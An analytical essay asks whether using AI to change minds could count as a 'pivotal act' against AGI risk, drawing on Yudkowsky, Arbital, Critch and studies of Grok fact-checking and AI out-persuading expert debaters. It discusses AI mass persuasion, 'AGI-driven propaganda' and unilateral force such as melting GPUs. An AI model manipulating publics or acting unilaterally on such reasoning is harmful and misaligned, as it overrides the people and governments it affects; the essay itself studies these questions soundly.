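# Whether changing minds with AI can count as a pivotal act

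## What a pivotal act is and why persuasion is a disputed example

A pivotal act is an action that decisively secures a good long-run outcome for humanity, or drastically raises the probability of one. The term comes from debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. Writers who use the term fear that somebody will build an AGI that destroys the world, and they usually picture a careful group using its own powerful AI to prevent this. Persuasion is a disputed example, in which someone would use AI to change the minds of leaders or whole publics so that nobody builds the dangerous system.

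Sceptics answer that persuaded people keep their chips and know-how, so they or their successors can start building again at any time. Sceptics also think an AI able to persuade the whole world would itself be dangerous. Defenders answer that people build AGI because they decide to, so a lasting political agreement would end the danger. Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to read the word "pivotal", and the people who introduced it wanted a very strict reading.

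### The acute risk period

People look for pivotal acts because they expect an acute risk period, during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the period more broadly. Its definition covers any means of destroying civilisation, including nuclear war, and the period ends when humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone. Arguments about pivotal acts mostly concern the narrower, AI-only sense.

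Eliezer Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. In a text conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, he sketched what might happen once AGI exists and its owners could scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors have it for the first three months to two years, and they can decide not to scale it up to the level where it destroys the world. Then the code spreads, too many actors hold it, and one of them scales it up that far. On this view, somebody has to use that initial period to do something that stops everyone who gets AGI later from destroying the world.

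Yudkowsky also argued that a pivotal act needs AGI, because if people could do it unaided, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act. He wanted the least dangerous use of an AGI that would still be enough.

The three months and the two years are his guesses, and he did not explain how he reached them. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics of such a moment and about how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI that threatens everyone, a phase Yudkowsky put at less than five years. Ngo did expect that people would take the prospect of AGI much more seriously by then, which leaves at least some room for persuasion.

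The sketch already contains some successful restraint, since the window exists only because a handful of actors choose not to scale up. Yudkowsky worries that restraint among four or five parties will not last once there are many more, so anyone who proposes persuasion as the solution has to explain how restraint would hold in the larger group.

Yudkowsky also said that no act powerful enough to qualify was inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics can respectably discuss. He therefore used melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that train and run AI) as a stand-in to convey the power required, and said he did not plan to do it. A political agreement, however, has to become respectable before anyone signs it. If Yudkowsky was right about the Overton window, persuasion would have to move it a very long way. If persuasion can do that, his remark was true of 2021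 but is not a permanent limit.

### A guarded term

Yudkowsky wrote up the concept of a pivotal act in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the LessWrong user Raemon recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020 and said it spread quickly when MIRI released its 2021 conversations. Raemon suspected that most people had picked up the term from context without reading the definition.

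Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI that wiped out humanity counted as a pivotal event. Researchers had no precise word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that "upset the current gameboard". The entry now uses "existential catastrophe" for the disasters. Under the newer usage, an action can qualify by securing a win outright or by drastically increasing the probability of one. Persuasion has to qualify in the second way, because changing minds could hardly secure a win alone when somebody would still have to work out how to build a safe AGI or make sure that nobody ever builds any.

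Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, which means that its users ask others not to stretch it. The worry is that someone will propose X as a way to save the world, learn that X matters less than they thought, and retreat to saying that X is still "relevant" through some chain of effects. In Arbital's example, a funder offers grants for AI safety and receives a paper on robotic cars that put truck drivers out of work. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows the economy, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link held, the paper would be one small contribution among thousands, and nobody would expect the outcome to depend on it.

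One of the pools Arbital lists is the friendliness of nations toward each other. Persuasion looks similar, because much of what people hope AI might do for politics (calmer debate, better-informed voters, less suspicion between rival states) would add to this sort of pool. Anyone defending persuasion as a pivotal act has to identify a specific decision that changing minds would produce and show what that decision would prevent.

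The guard applies to weak arguments, though, and does not exclude whole categories of action. Another of Arbital's cases is an untrusted AI, sealed off so that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have machine-checkable proofs. Such a device might advance mathematics, which might help with AI safety, but it would not change the basic rules of the contest to build AGI. The entry nevertheless allows that some reader may think of a spectacularly clever use for the device, in which case MIRI would make it a priority. Persuasion should likewise be considered unlikely to be pivotal at first, while leaving open the possibility that someone will find a way to make it so.

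### The deck of cards

The same page illustrates the standard by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. A red ace is a good superintelligence, a black ace is a catastrophic one, and the other cards are lesser technologies, such as chess programs or voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops it.

A Joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace is astronomically significant, but not necessarily good, because it rules out the red aces too. A card that changes the aces remaining in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal even though the deal continues. Arbital offers this as a metaphor for giving a group of researchers vastly more time to think. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either.

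Arbital does not say where between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty an act becomes pivotal. It concedes that nobody would need this sort of qualitative sorting if solid numbers for each intervention were available, and that they are unlikely to be. Reasonable people would therefore disagree about whether a campaign that raised the odds from 50% to 65% was pivotal. The card analogy works well enough at the extremes. An effort that makes the public somewhat more worried about AI resembles the 51% card until someone shows otherwise. A worldwide agreement not to build AGI aims to be the Joker, but it would leave people able to build AGI and rely on them not to.

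### World government as a borderline case

Arbital's examples of potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence far beyond its present range and using a limited AGI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. It lists curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as events that are not astronomically significant. Its two borderline cases are a gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120 and a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies.

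The second of these entries, world government with monitoring, is the closest on the page to what persuasion could produce, since it is the only political arrangement there. Yudkowsky lists it as borderline rather than with the cancer cure, so the definition does not rule out politics. But the arrangement is extreme, because a single authority governs everyone and can see what people are building. Most of what a persuaded world might plausibly adopt would be weaker, such as a treaty that a few states stay out of or a set of promises that nobody inspects. If world government with monitoring only just counts as borderline, these weaker arrangements fall short of even that.

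The list does not explain why the entry is borderline. One reason to count it as a pivotal act is that a government that reliably stopped every dangerous project would do much the same job as the limited AGI on the list of pivotal acts, which counts even when the prevention is temporary. But governments are run by people, and they can fall, miss a hidden project, or decide to build the dangerous system themselves. The entry may be borderline because its effect depends on people continuing to make the right decisions, a weakness shared by every proposal to save the world by changing minds.

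### Acts, processes and persuasion

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepted that humanity needs to pivot onto a safer path but objected to having one person, institution or AI system carry out the whole pivot. He proposed a pivotal process instead, in which many actors bring about the same change in steps. He imagined, as an example, an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own jurisdictions.

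Critch thought the process safer because it changes the world piecemeal. He also thought it more practical, because a laboratory that plans to remake the world by itself frightens its rivals into racing and has to recruit people who are willing to violate other people's property and borders. He granted that the process demands a great deal of coordination and did not claim that humanity would manage it.

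Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who runs the pulse emitters, how they monitor every computer in the world, and what happens to a country that refuses to submit its machines. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and that a proposal can easily sound gentler because its author has left out the details. Nobody can judge whether an alternative is less scary until someone states it less vaguely. This demand for detail is fair, and persuasion proposals often fail to meet it. "Use AI to change people's minds" doesn't specify whose minds, what those people then commit to, or what happens to those who remain unconvinced.

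Another commenter worried that talking about processes would encourage plans with so many steps and participants that nobody could spot the flaw, or design by committee that comes too late. The same commenter noted that "safer" can mean doing less harm directly or leading to less harm overall. When the US regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that tests could do, but the lack of tests led to far more harm. A cautious process could likewise do no damage itself and still fail to stop someone else from building dangerous AGI.

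A third commenter complained from the opposite direction that the definition of a pivotal act stops people from considering gradual change. The commenter's example was a process with an 80% chance of making 20% of AI developers a year take safety seriously. This is persuasion, and it shows what people can overlook when they argue over terms. Many small shifts of this kind could add up to a new equilibrium. But the pace looks slow for Yudkowsky's window, because two years at 20% a year would persuade 40% of developers and leave the other 60% free to carry on. The campaign would have to start years before the window opens and win over the last holdouts as easily as the first converts, which campaigns don't usually do.

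Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either of Critch's categories. Suppose a company's AI talks to the leaders of the major powers and they sign a treaty. The company started the change, but the leaders made it, and their parliaments and inspectors have to maintain it. Whether one agent did this depends on how free the leaders were to refuse. If the AI laid out evidence and the leaders argued with it, took advice and sometimes refused, then many people produced the treaty. If the AI could reliably bring any listener to agree, the signatures were a formality and the company acted through the leaders. This is a problem for defenders of persuasion, because the more dependable it is, the more it resembles the unilateral acts that alarmed Critch, and the less dependable it is, the more it looks like one good influence among many, which Yudkowsky guards the term to exclude.

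Some people think the vocabulary of pivotal acts does more harm than good. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one critic compared AI with a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of defence and very little from heroic interventions. A defender of the term answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that general truths about complex systems don't help us predict an exception. Raemon argued more modestly that people who dislike the concept should stop using the word rather than change its meaning, but that they still need to explain how the acute risk period ends, because many plans that sound helpful wouldn't end it, even if they were all combined.

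### Three tests

These arguments yield three questions to put to any proposal for changing minds with AI:

1. Does it change the odds drastically?
2. Does the change last until the danger is resolved?
3. Could an AI do it that is weak enough to be safe, and does it need AI at all?

The question about odds follows from the definition and the deck of cards. Answering it requires comparing the world with the persuasion to the world without it, so popularity or a high success rate in conversation is not an answer. A chatbot might change the opinion of every person who talks to it and still leave the chance of catastrophe about the same, if those people have no say over what the laboratories build.

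Persuasion has particular trouble lasting long enough because it leaves a remaining capability, meaning the chips, knowledge and people with which someone could still build AGI. Raemon complained that people were stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter added that a delay does count if it comes with a second plan that turns the time into a lasting good outcome. For example, six years are enough if humanity has a plan that succeeds as long as everyone survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without such a plan, people must be able to extend the delay for as long as they turn out to need. The commenter preferred the open-ended kind, since "we will manage this entirely new thing within so many years" is a sort of assumption that reality often violates. An agreement therefore has to last only until the problem is solved, but nobody knows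 how long that will take.

The remaining question on Arbital is which pivotal act would let people build an AI that does that act and not certain other things, so that the AI is much safer to build. A proposal can fail by being too weak to save the world or too dangerous to build. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but saves nobody. An AI that could save the world by overwhelming force would be powerful enough, but its makers would have to control something able to destroy the world. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could perform while being passively safe, meaning that it lacks the ability to do great harm whatever its goals. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. Persuasion may not qualify, although talking seems harmless next to nanotechnology. A sufficiently strong persuader might need to model human psychology in tremendous detail, which Yudkowsky ranked in the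 2021 conversation as more dangerous for an AI to do than engineering nanosystems.

But if people can do the persuading themselves, the AI is unnecessary. MIRI now acts on something like this possibility. It changed its strategy in 2023 to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). It judged that governments were more likely to act than it had once thought, but that public opinion still had to shift further. An agreement that people won this way could pass the tests of odds and duration and be as pivotal as anything on Arbital's list. It would give no one a reason to build a persuasive AI unless the AI could win an agreement that people could not, or win one sooner.

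## A chatbot that improves public debate, compared with uploaded researchers

Yudkowsky has rejected one proposal for saving the world by changing minds. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he considered "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter" to improve public reasoning with scientifically literate arguments about everything. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so he was imagining a better chatbot than the public had. He thought the project would be cool but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act. He takes this as a reason for no single group to attempt one.

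On Arbital, though, Yudkowsky counted an act as pivotal even though it also works indirectly. He imagined an AI that can build molecular machines but does not model human minds in great detail. Its makers have it design a device that scans human brains and runs the scans as software, then use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they might fail. If the chatbot were ruled out because it depends on other people's later efforts, the uploads would be ruled out too, so some other difference must explain why Yudkowsky treats them differently.

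### What the uploads supply

Running 10,000 times faster than normal, an uploaded researcher would do a century of thinking in less than four days, and fifty of them would do half a million years of work every calendar year. The work would also be serial, so each idea could build on the one before, which hiring more staff can't achieve. Without uploading, the same fifty people would be in an arms race against the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check anything.

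Yudkowsky counts uploaded researchers as pivotal because the world would otherwise have none. He wrote that strained arguments for calling something pivotal often include a step where the thing becomes "an input into a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. A chatbot that argues well on Twitter is such an input, because people already get arguments and corrections from newspapers, teachers, scientists, relatives and many strangers online.

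One more input to public debate might matter little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public debate as a whole adds twenty percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and has a thousand equal inputs. One more input would then add 0.02 points. A chatbot as useful as a hundred inputs would add two points, which is close to the effect of Arbital's card that moves the odds from 50% to 51%.

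Being the only one of its kind is not enough to make a machine's use a pivotal act. The sealed theorem-checker that Yudkowsky excluded would also be a new sort of device, but it produces only mathematics, which the world can get from many other sources. The test therefore has to be whether the world would otherwise lack what the machine produces, and whether the outcome depends on it. Uploaded researchers would supply the time that alignment researchers lack in a race. The chatbot would supply public argument, but it is hard to believe that laboratories keep building because the public has heard too few arguments.

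The weakness of this test is that almost any contribution looks small if the pool is big enough. The fifty uploaded researchers also add to a pool, since other people work on alignment too. They pass the test only because they work so fast that everyone else's contribution is tiny, not because uploading made them cleverer. Yudkowsky has in effect accepted that enough of an ordinary thing can be pivotal, which helps defenders of persuasion. They could propose an AI that argues no better than a competent person but holds millions of conversations at once. Yudkowsky's half-sentence remark about GPT-4 doesn't specify how much arguing he had in mind.

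### Why Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts

His general argument would rule out the larger version too, if it works. It runs across several items of his list, and in order the steps are roughly these:

1. As in his 2021 sketch, the ability to destroy the world spreads, now to five more groups within two years by his estimate, so restraint among the leaders only delays the danger.
2. Building a weak, harmless AI does nothing about those other groups.
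3. Somebody therefore has to do one very large thing that prevents every other project from destroying the world.
4. People cannot do this thing unaided, or they could do it now. Other builders don't want anyone to stop them, and they are about as strong as the people who would try.
5. The AI must therefore be able to do things that its makers could not work out how to do themselves.
6. An AI with that much ability is dangerous unless its makers have got its goals right, so it is not passively safe.

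Any AI capable of a pivotal act is therefore too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe. This includes an AI used to upload researchers, since an AI that can design molecular machines could do enormous harm. Yudkowsky accepts uploading as a pivotal act but would not call it a weak one. The chatbot is safe enough, but too weak to perform a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky used "burn all GPUs" as a stand-in for a pivotal act, though he calls it a mild overestimate of what is needed. Nanomachines would have to find chips all over a very complicated world, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. He used the example mainly to check other people's plans. When someone proposes a way to make an AI safe, he asks whether it would work on a system able to shut down every GPU on Earth. Often either the system could not do anything that powerful, or the proposal would not make such a system safe.

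A commenter on Critch's earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, pointed out that even melting the GPUs would fall short, since someone would also have to prevent people from making new ones. The factories and engineers would remain, so that plan also depends on continued monitoring. It seems more permanent than persuasion, which critics fault for leaving the chips in place, partly because descriptions of it leave out the monitoring.

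Another commenter, under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggested that thousands of fast uploaded copies of the best thinkers could track AGI projects around the world and intervene in particular places before anything dangerous happened. This would still be an act of force, though a much smaller one than burning everybody's hardware.

Persuasion is most relevant to the claim that the other builders don't want anyone to stop them. How much power a halt requires depends on how many people resist it. Burning all the GPUs is the right measure if every owner refuses to switch them off. If most owners agreed, governments might be able to find and stop the rest with ordinary inspectors and police. Yudkowsky assumes that what the rival laboratories want is fixed, but a persuader that can change what they want does not have to overpower them.

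Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the list item by item later in 2022. Some of their answers, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, depend on whether people can cooperate. One agreed that a weak AI is not enough, but only assuming the world can't agree to avoid AGI. Another disagreed because narrow AI (an AI good at a limited set of tasks) could help people cooperate. One thought that cooperation, or people helped by narrow AI, could end the acute risk period without any AI having dangerous capabilities. The answers are only a sentence or two long, and none includes a plan. Two of those who disagreed that weak AI is insufficient said they disagreed more on principle, and that using somewhat narrow systems was still an unsolved problem.

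Yudkowsky can still reasonably ask why the rivals haven't changed their minds already. People can make ordinary arguments without an AI, and if only extraordinary arguments would work, an AI able to find them may be the kind of system he fears. Persuasion with a weak AI would therefore help only if ordinary arguments could persuade the rivals but people cannot deliver enough of them in time.

There is probably some gap between what people had done by 2022 and what they are able to do, particularly in politics, where the same argument can fail one year and succeed the next. One of the DeepMind respondents thought worldwide restraint very hard and unlikely, but noted that extreme things can happen in global politics in extreme circumstances. But if an argument succeeds because circumstances have changed, an AI that repeats it adds little.

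### What chatbots did on Twitter

Twitter, now called X, now has a chatbot roughly like the one Yudkowsky imagined. Users can tag Grok, made by the AI company xAI, under any post and get a public answer. Unlike his version, Grok mostly replies only when asked, and it has a deliberately humorous persona. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from its first twelve weeks on the site, between March and May 2025.

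Grok's median answer arrived in 2.68 minutes, whereas human-written corrections that other users had rated helpful took a median of 21 hours to appear after the original post. Grok also worked across languages, and more than half the prompts were not in English. About 54% of prompts asked for information or for a check on whether something was true. But 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once, and the median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so Grok mostly informed the person who had asked.

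Demand still kept growing. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The researchers who made that count also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok was about as reliable as a professional, but the measure is weak because the professionals often disagreed. In Wack and Warren's own sample, from early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

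Wack and Warren's sample also shows that a chatbot can supply most of the content in a pool. X's other correction system, Community Notes, lets users write notes on misleading posts and displays the ones that people with differing views rate as helpful. For every post in the sample with a displayed note, Grok had given about thirty answers. This ratio is biased in Grok's favor because the sample contains only posts that somebody had asked it about. A displayed note also appears under the post for every reader, while few people see a Grok reply.

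Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested something closer to Yudkowsky's idea, an AI that volunteers corrections. They compared 1,614 Community Notes that their system wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes as helpful more often. The gap was around ten percentage points in the centre and narrowed toward the political extremes. So an AI can improve on human contributors in writing corrections that people of different politics accept, which is the kind of thing optimists about AI and public reasoning hope for.

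Yet only 13% of the AI's notes were shown publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X let AI writers work only on posts that enough users had already flagged, so human notes usually came earlier and collected more ratings. When they recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes did slightly better (0.21 against 0.18 on X's helpfulness scale).

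Chatbots can also displace existing contributions to public debate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary work that associates the launch of the Grok and Perplexity bots with lower use of Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts and found that the number of questions put to Grok did not predict whether a post later received a helpful note. These findings are compatible, because people could be writing fewer notes overall even if questions to Grok don't predict which posts receive helpful ones. If chatbots do displace notes, they improve public debate less than their output alone suggests.

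Chatbots have modestly improved the accuracy of individual beliefs in experiments. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that people who received personalised replies from a chatbot moved their ratings of true and false statements toward accuracy by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.10 in a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI may also argue better than specialists. But no study cited here measured whether anyone changed their mind about building AGI. Grok also belongs to a company that is competing to build more capable AI.

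### Cheap labour and scarce attention

Most of the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot comes from recruiting people to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that computing costs about $0.05 per conversation in an election campaign. With recruitment through online adverts included, the total is $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per vote gained. Other ways of running the chatbot campaign lower this to between $48 and $53 per vote, compared with an estimated $100 for conventional campaigning.

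Nearly all of the $3.68 therefore goes on getting somebody to start the conversation. If the computing were free, the campaign would save five cents. An AI that produces unlimited words doesn't remove the main constraint, which is that people have to agree to talk to it. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a related argument, that the effect of digital content depends on how many people encounter it as well as on how persuasive it is.

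A hundred million conversations at $3.68 each would cost about $368 million, which a rich government or company could pay. The real cost would be higher, because willing listeners would become harder to find as the campaign went on. One of the estimates assumes that a conversation shifts the vote by five percentage points, which would decide many elections if it held across a country. A human campaign could not easily staff a hundred million conversations, so the chatbot's scale might matter a good deal in a close vote on AI.

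The chatbot still has a disadvantage compared with the uploads. The uploaded researchers don't have to wait for other people, so making them 10,000 times faster gets the research done 10,000 times sooner. A faster chatbot still has to wait for people to read, think and talk things over with others. It can talk to many people at once, but it can't speed up any one person's thinking or a parliament's decisions.

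In Yudkowsky's example only one group has uploads, whereas anyone can rent a chatbot. A company that opposes a halt can buy the same conversations at the same price to argue the other way, and probably would, since it has more money at stake than the people asking for a halt. The two sides' efforts might then largely cancel out. A persuader with exclusive access to a much stronger AI would avoid this problem but would have to control that AI.

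### Small changes and tipping points

In the invented calculation about the thousand inputs, each input adds the same amount, but opinion may not change that way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed in the laboratory that a small group can overturn a convention once it reaches a critical size (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*).

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes the experiment. Ten groups of twenty people earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm, in effect a shared name for something. Once a group had agreed, activists working for the researchers began to push a different name. Coalitions smaller than 25% of the group failed. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that nothing changed with four activists, but everybody switched with five. He said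 that people just below the threshold tend to give up because they see little effect and cannot tell how close they are.

If opinion about AI behaves like this, a chatbot that shifted a few people could have far more effect than its share of the pool suggests. Many small shifts could produce nothing for years and then a sudden large change. Ordinary inputs could together be pivotal in this way, and Arbital's examples don't include a mechanism like it.

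The experiment's incentives differ from those in the AI problem, however. Participants earned money by matching one another, so once a new name became common, everyone had a reason to adopt it. A laboratory that continues after its rivals have stopped may expect to become very rich, and a state may expect a military advantage, so a growing consensus to stop makes continuing more tempting. This incentive disappears only if the holdouts believe that AGI would kill them too. A campaign would therefore have to convince the people who could build AGI that it would kill them, because general unease about AI would not be enough.

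Centola's activists also never wavered, whereas someone whose view a chatbot has moved five points on a scale may not argue with colleagues, vote on the issue or remember it next month. Groups of twenty strangers choosing a name also have no newspapers, parties or governments, so the 25% figure probably doesn't apply to countries. The finding that progress can be invisible until quite late may still apply.

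In the discussion under Critch's post, people disagreed about whether the world generally changes this way. The commenter who objected that the definition of a pivotal act rules out small cumulative shifts attributed the disagreement to deep prior beliefs about whether change is smooth or sudden. They gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Their opponent replied that a pivotal act is like a specific key for a specific lock, because a good outcome requires many particular things to go right. On that view, a tipping point is useful if it leads to a decision to stop building AGI everywhere, but a shift toward better-informed debate or greater caution in general would not be enough.

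### From opinion to policy, at home and abroad

Public opinion might not need to change. One of the DeepMind respondents argued that only a tiny group wants to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and that the vast majority of the world would support not building it, preferring many more limited systems. The respondent thought that some people representing this majority would get others not to build it, and suggested using AI to explain the risks and help people adopt stronger restrictions. The respondent's only evidence was that giving AIs a major influence over large parts of society was probably already unpopular.

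If that is right, persuading the public adds to a majority that already exists but lacks ways to get what it wants from a few companies and governments. MIRI, however, judges that public opinion has to shift further. Both could be true, since people may oppose AGI when asked but not care enough to vote on it. In that case, an AI that made people care more, or helped them draft laws and organise, would do more good than one that only changed their stated opinions.

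Critics of persuasion also object that a campaign in one country cannot stop state research in another. A mass media campaign in the United States might close American laboratories, but it is hard to see how it would close Chinese ones. China blocks X, and its government can decide what its laboratories do without having to win an election. A campaign that succeeded in only one country would stop the leading projects but leave the next ones running. By the standard Yudkowsky applied to the chatbot, such a campaign would fail, because the world might survive only six months longer.

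This objection seems to me decisive against most versions of the chatbot.

This argument is weaker where the remaining projects are far behind. One DeepMind respondent thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least buy time, especially if AGI came soon. Cooperation could do this only if no one outside the group were close to building AGI.

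To close the gap, a persuader would also have to reach foreign leaders, or win over one government strong enough to bargain with the others. A commenter on Critch's earlier post suggested "AGI-driven propaganda" as a pivotal act that need not anger the world's governments. But governments that discovered it would surely be angry, since they already treat foreign propaganda as a hostile act. According to another comment in the same discussion, an AGI that could safely destroy the world's GPUs might be about as hard to build as a fully safe superintelligence. This better supports the case for persuasion, because it means that getting several governments to agree, though it looks hopeless, is not obviously harder than acting alone.

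### Persuaders and enforcers

If the campaign persuades leaders to order and enforce a halt, inspectors, courts and customs officers will then stop AGI. This raises the question of whether the pivotal act was theirs or the persuader's.

Critch separates the pivotal outcome from the acts that lead to it. Here the outcome is the enforced halt, and several people can each have done something necessary for it. Similarly, in Arbital's uploading example, the uploaded researchers do the work that might save the world, but Yudkowsky calls the uploading itself pivotal because it drastically changes the best strategy. By the same reasoning, a persuader's act can count as pivotal even though others enforce the halt.

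Persuading leaders to enforce a halt is pivotal only if they were unlikely to act otherwise and are likely to enforce the halt once persuaded. If a campaign raised the chance of an enforced halt from 10% to 70%, it would be pivotal on any reasonable reading. If protests, scientists and rival politicians had already raised the chance to 65%, the campaign would have added five points and been one of many causes.

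Whether an act is pivotal depends on how far it shifts the odds, judged by what people could have known beforehand. Showing that the halt would have failed without the campaign is therefore not enough. In Centola's groups of twenty, five activists succeeded and four failed, so removing any one of the five would have undone the result. Each was necessary, but it would be odd to say that each had carried out a pivotal act. A campaign could likewise be necessary only because it was lucky in its timing and happened to supply the last few converts.

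The enforcers have a stronger claim to having carried out a pivotal act. A persuader's part can end when the leaders sign, but a halt lasts only as long as someone keeps finding and stopping the projects that break it. If enforcement lapses after two years, the persuasion was not pivotal either, even if it fully convinced the people who signed.

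## AI against expert human persuaders: what experiments have measured

A campaign to stop people from building AGI would have to change minds and keep them changed. Researchers have measured how well AI does both on other subjects. The main comparison with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They released it in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up survey. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

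### Debaters and canvassers against chatbots

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference between a group's final ratings and the control group's.

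The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue. They received £30 an hour for their research, a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI, and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Another group had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

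| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 championship debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

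The AI moved people by roughly 13 points, while the best individual persuader, a coached debater, moved them by an estimated 9.9. The AI also had a larger effect on all ten issues. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

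Earlier results were mixed. The 2026 team cites work suggesting that some chatbots could match or beat ordinary online workers. But in one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than human persuasion on three policy questions, and did slightly worse on average. Newer models may explain some of the difference from the 2026 results, but Claude also wrote less in that experiment. It wrote a median of 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the 2026 systems wrote in an average reply.

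### Why the AI won

The 2026 systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and delayed them by about as long, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That correlation rests on only 13 data points, but together with the restricted AI's results it is fairly strong evidence that the advantage comes from volume.

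*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, points the same way. In it, 19 models argued 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain, following one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation in political psychology did worse than being told only to be persuasive: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the patient, listening style called deep canvassing.

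Models became only 0.43 points more persuasive on average when given the participant's own explanation of their view and, in some cases, their age, gender and party. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. The developer's later training mattered more. For example, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

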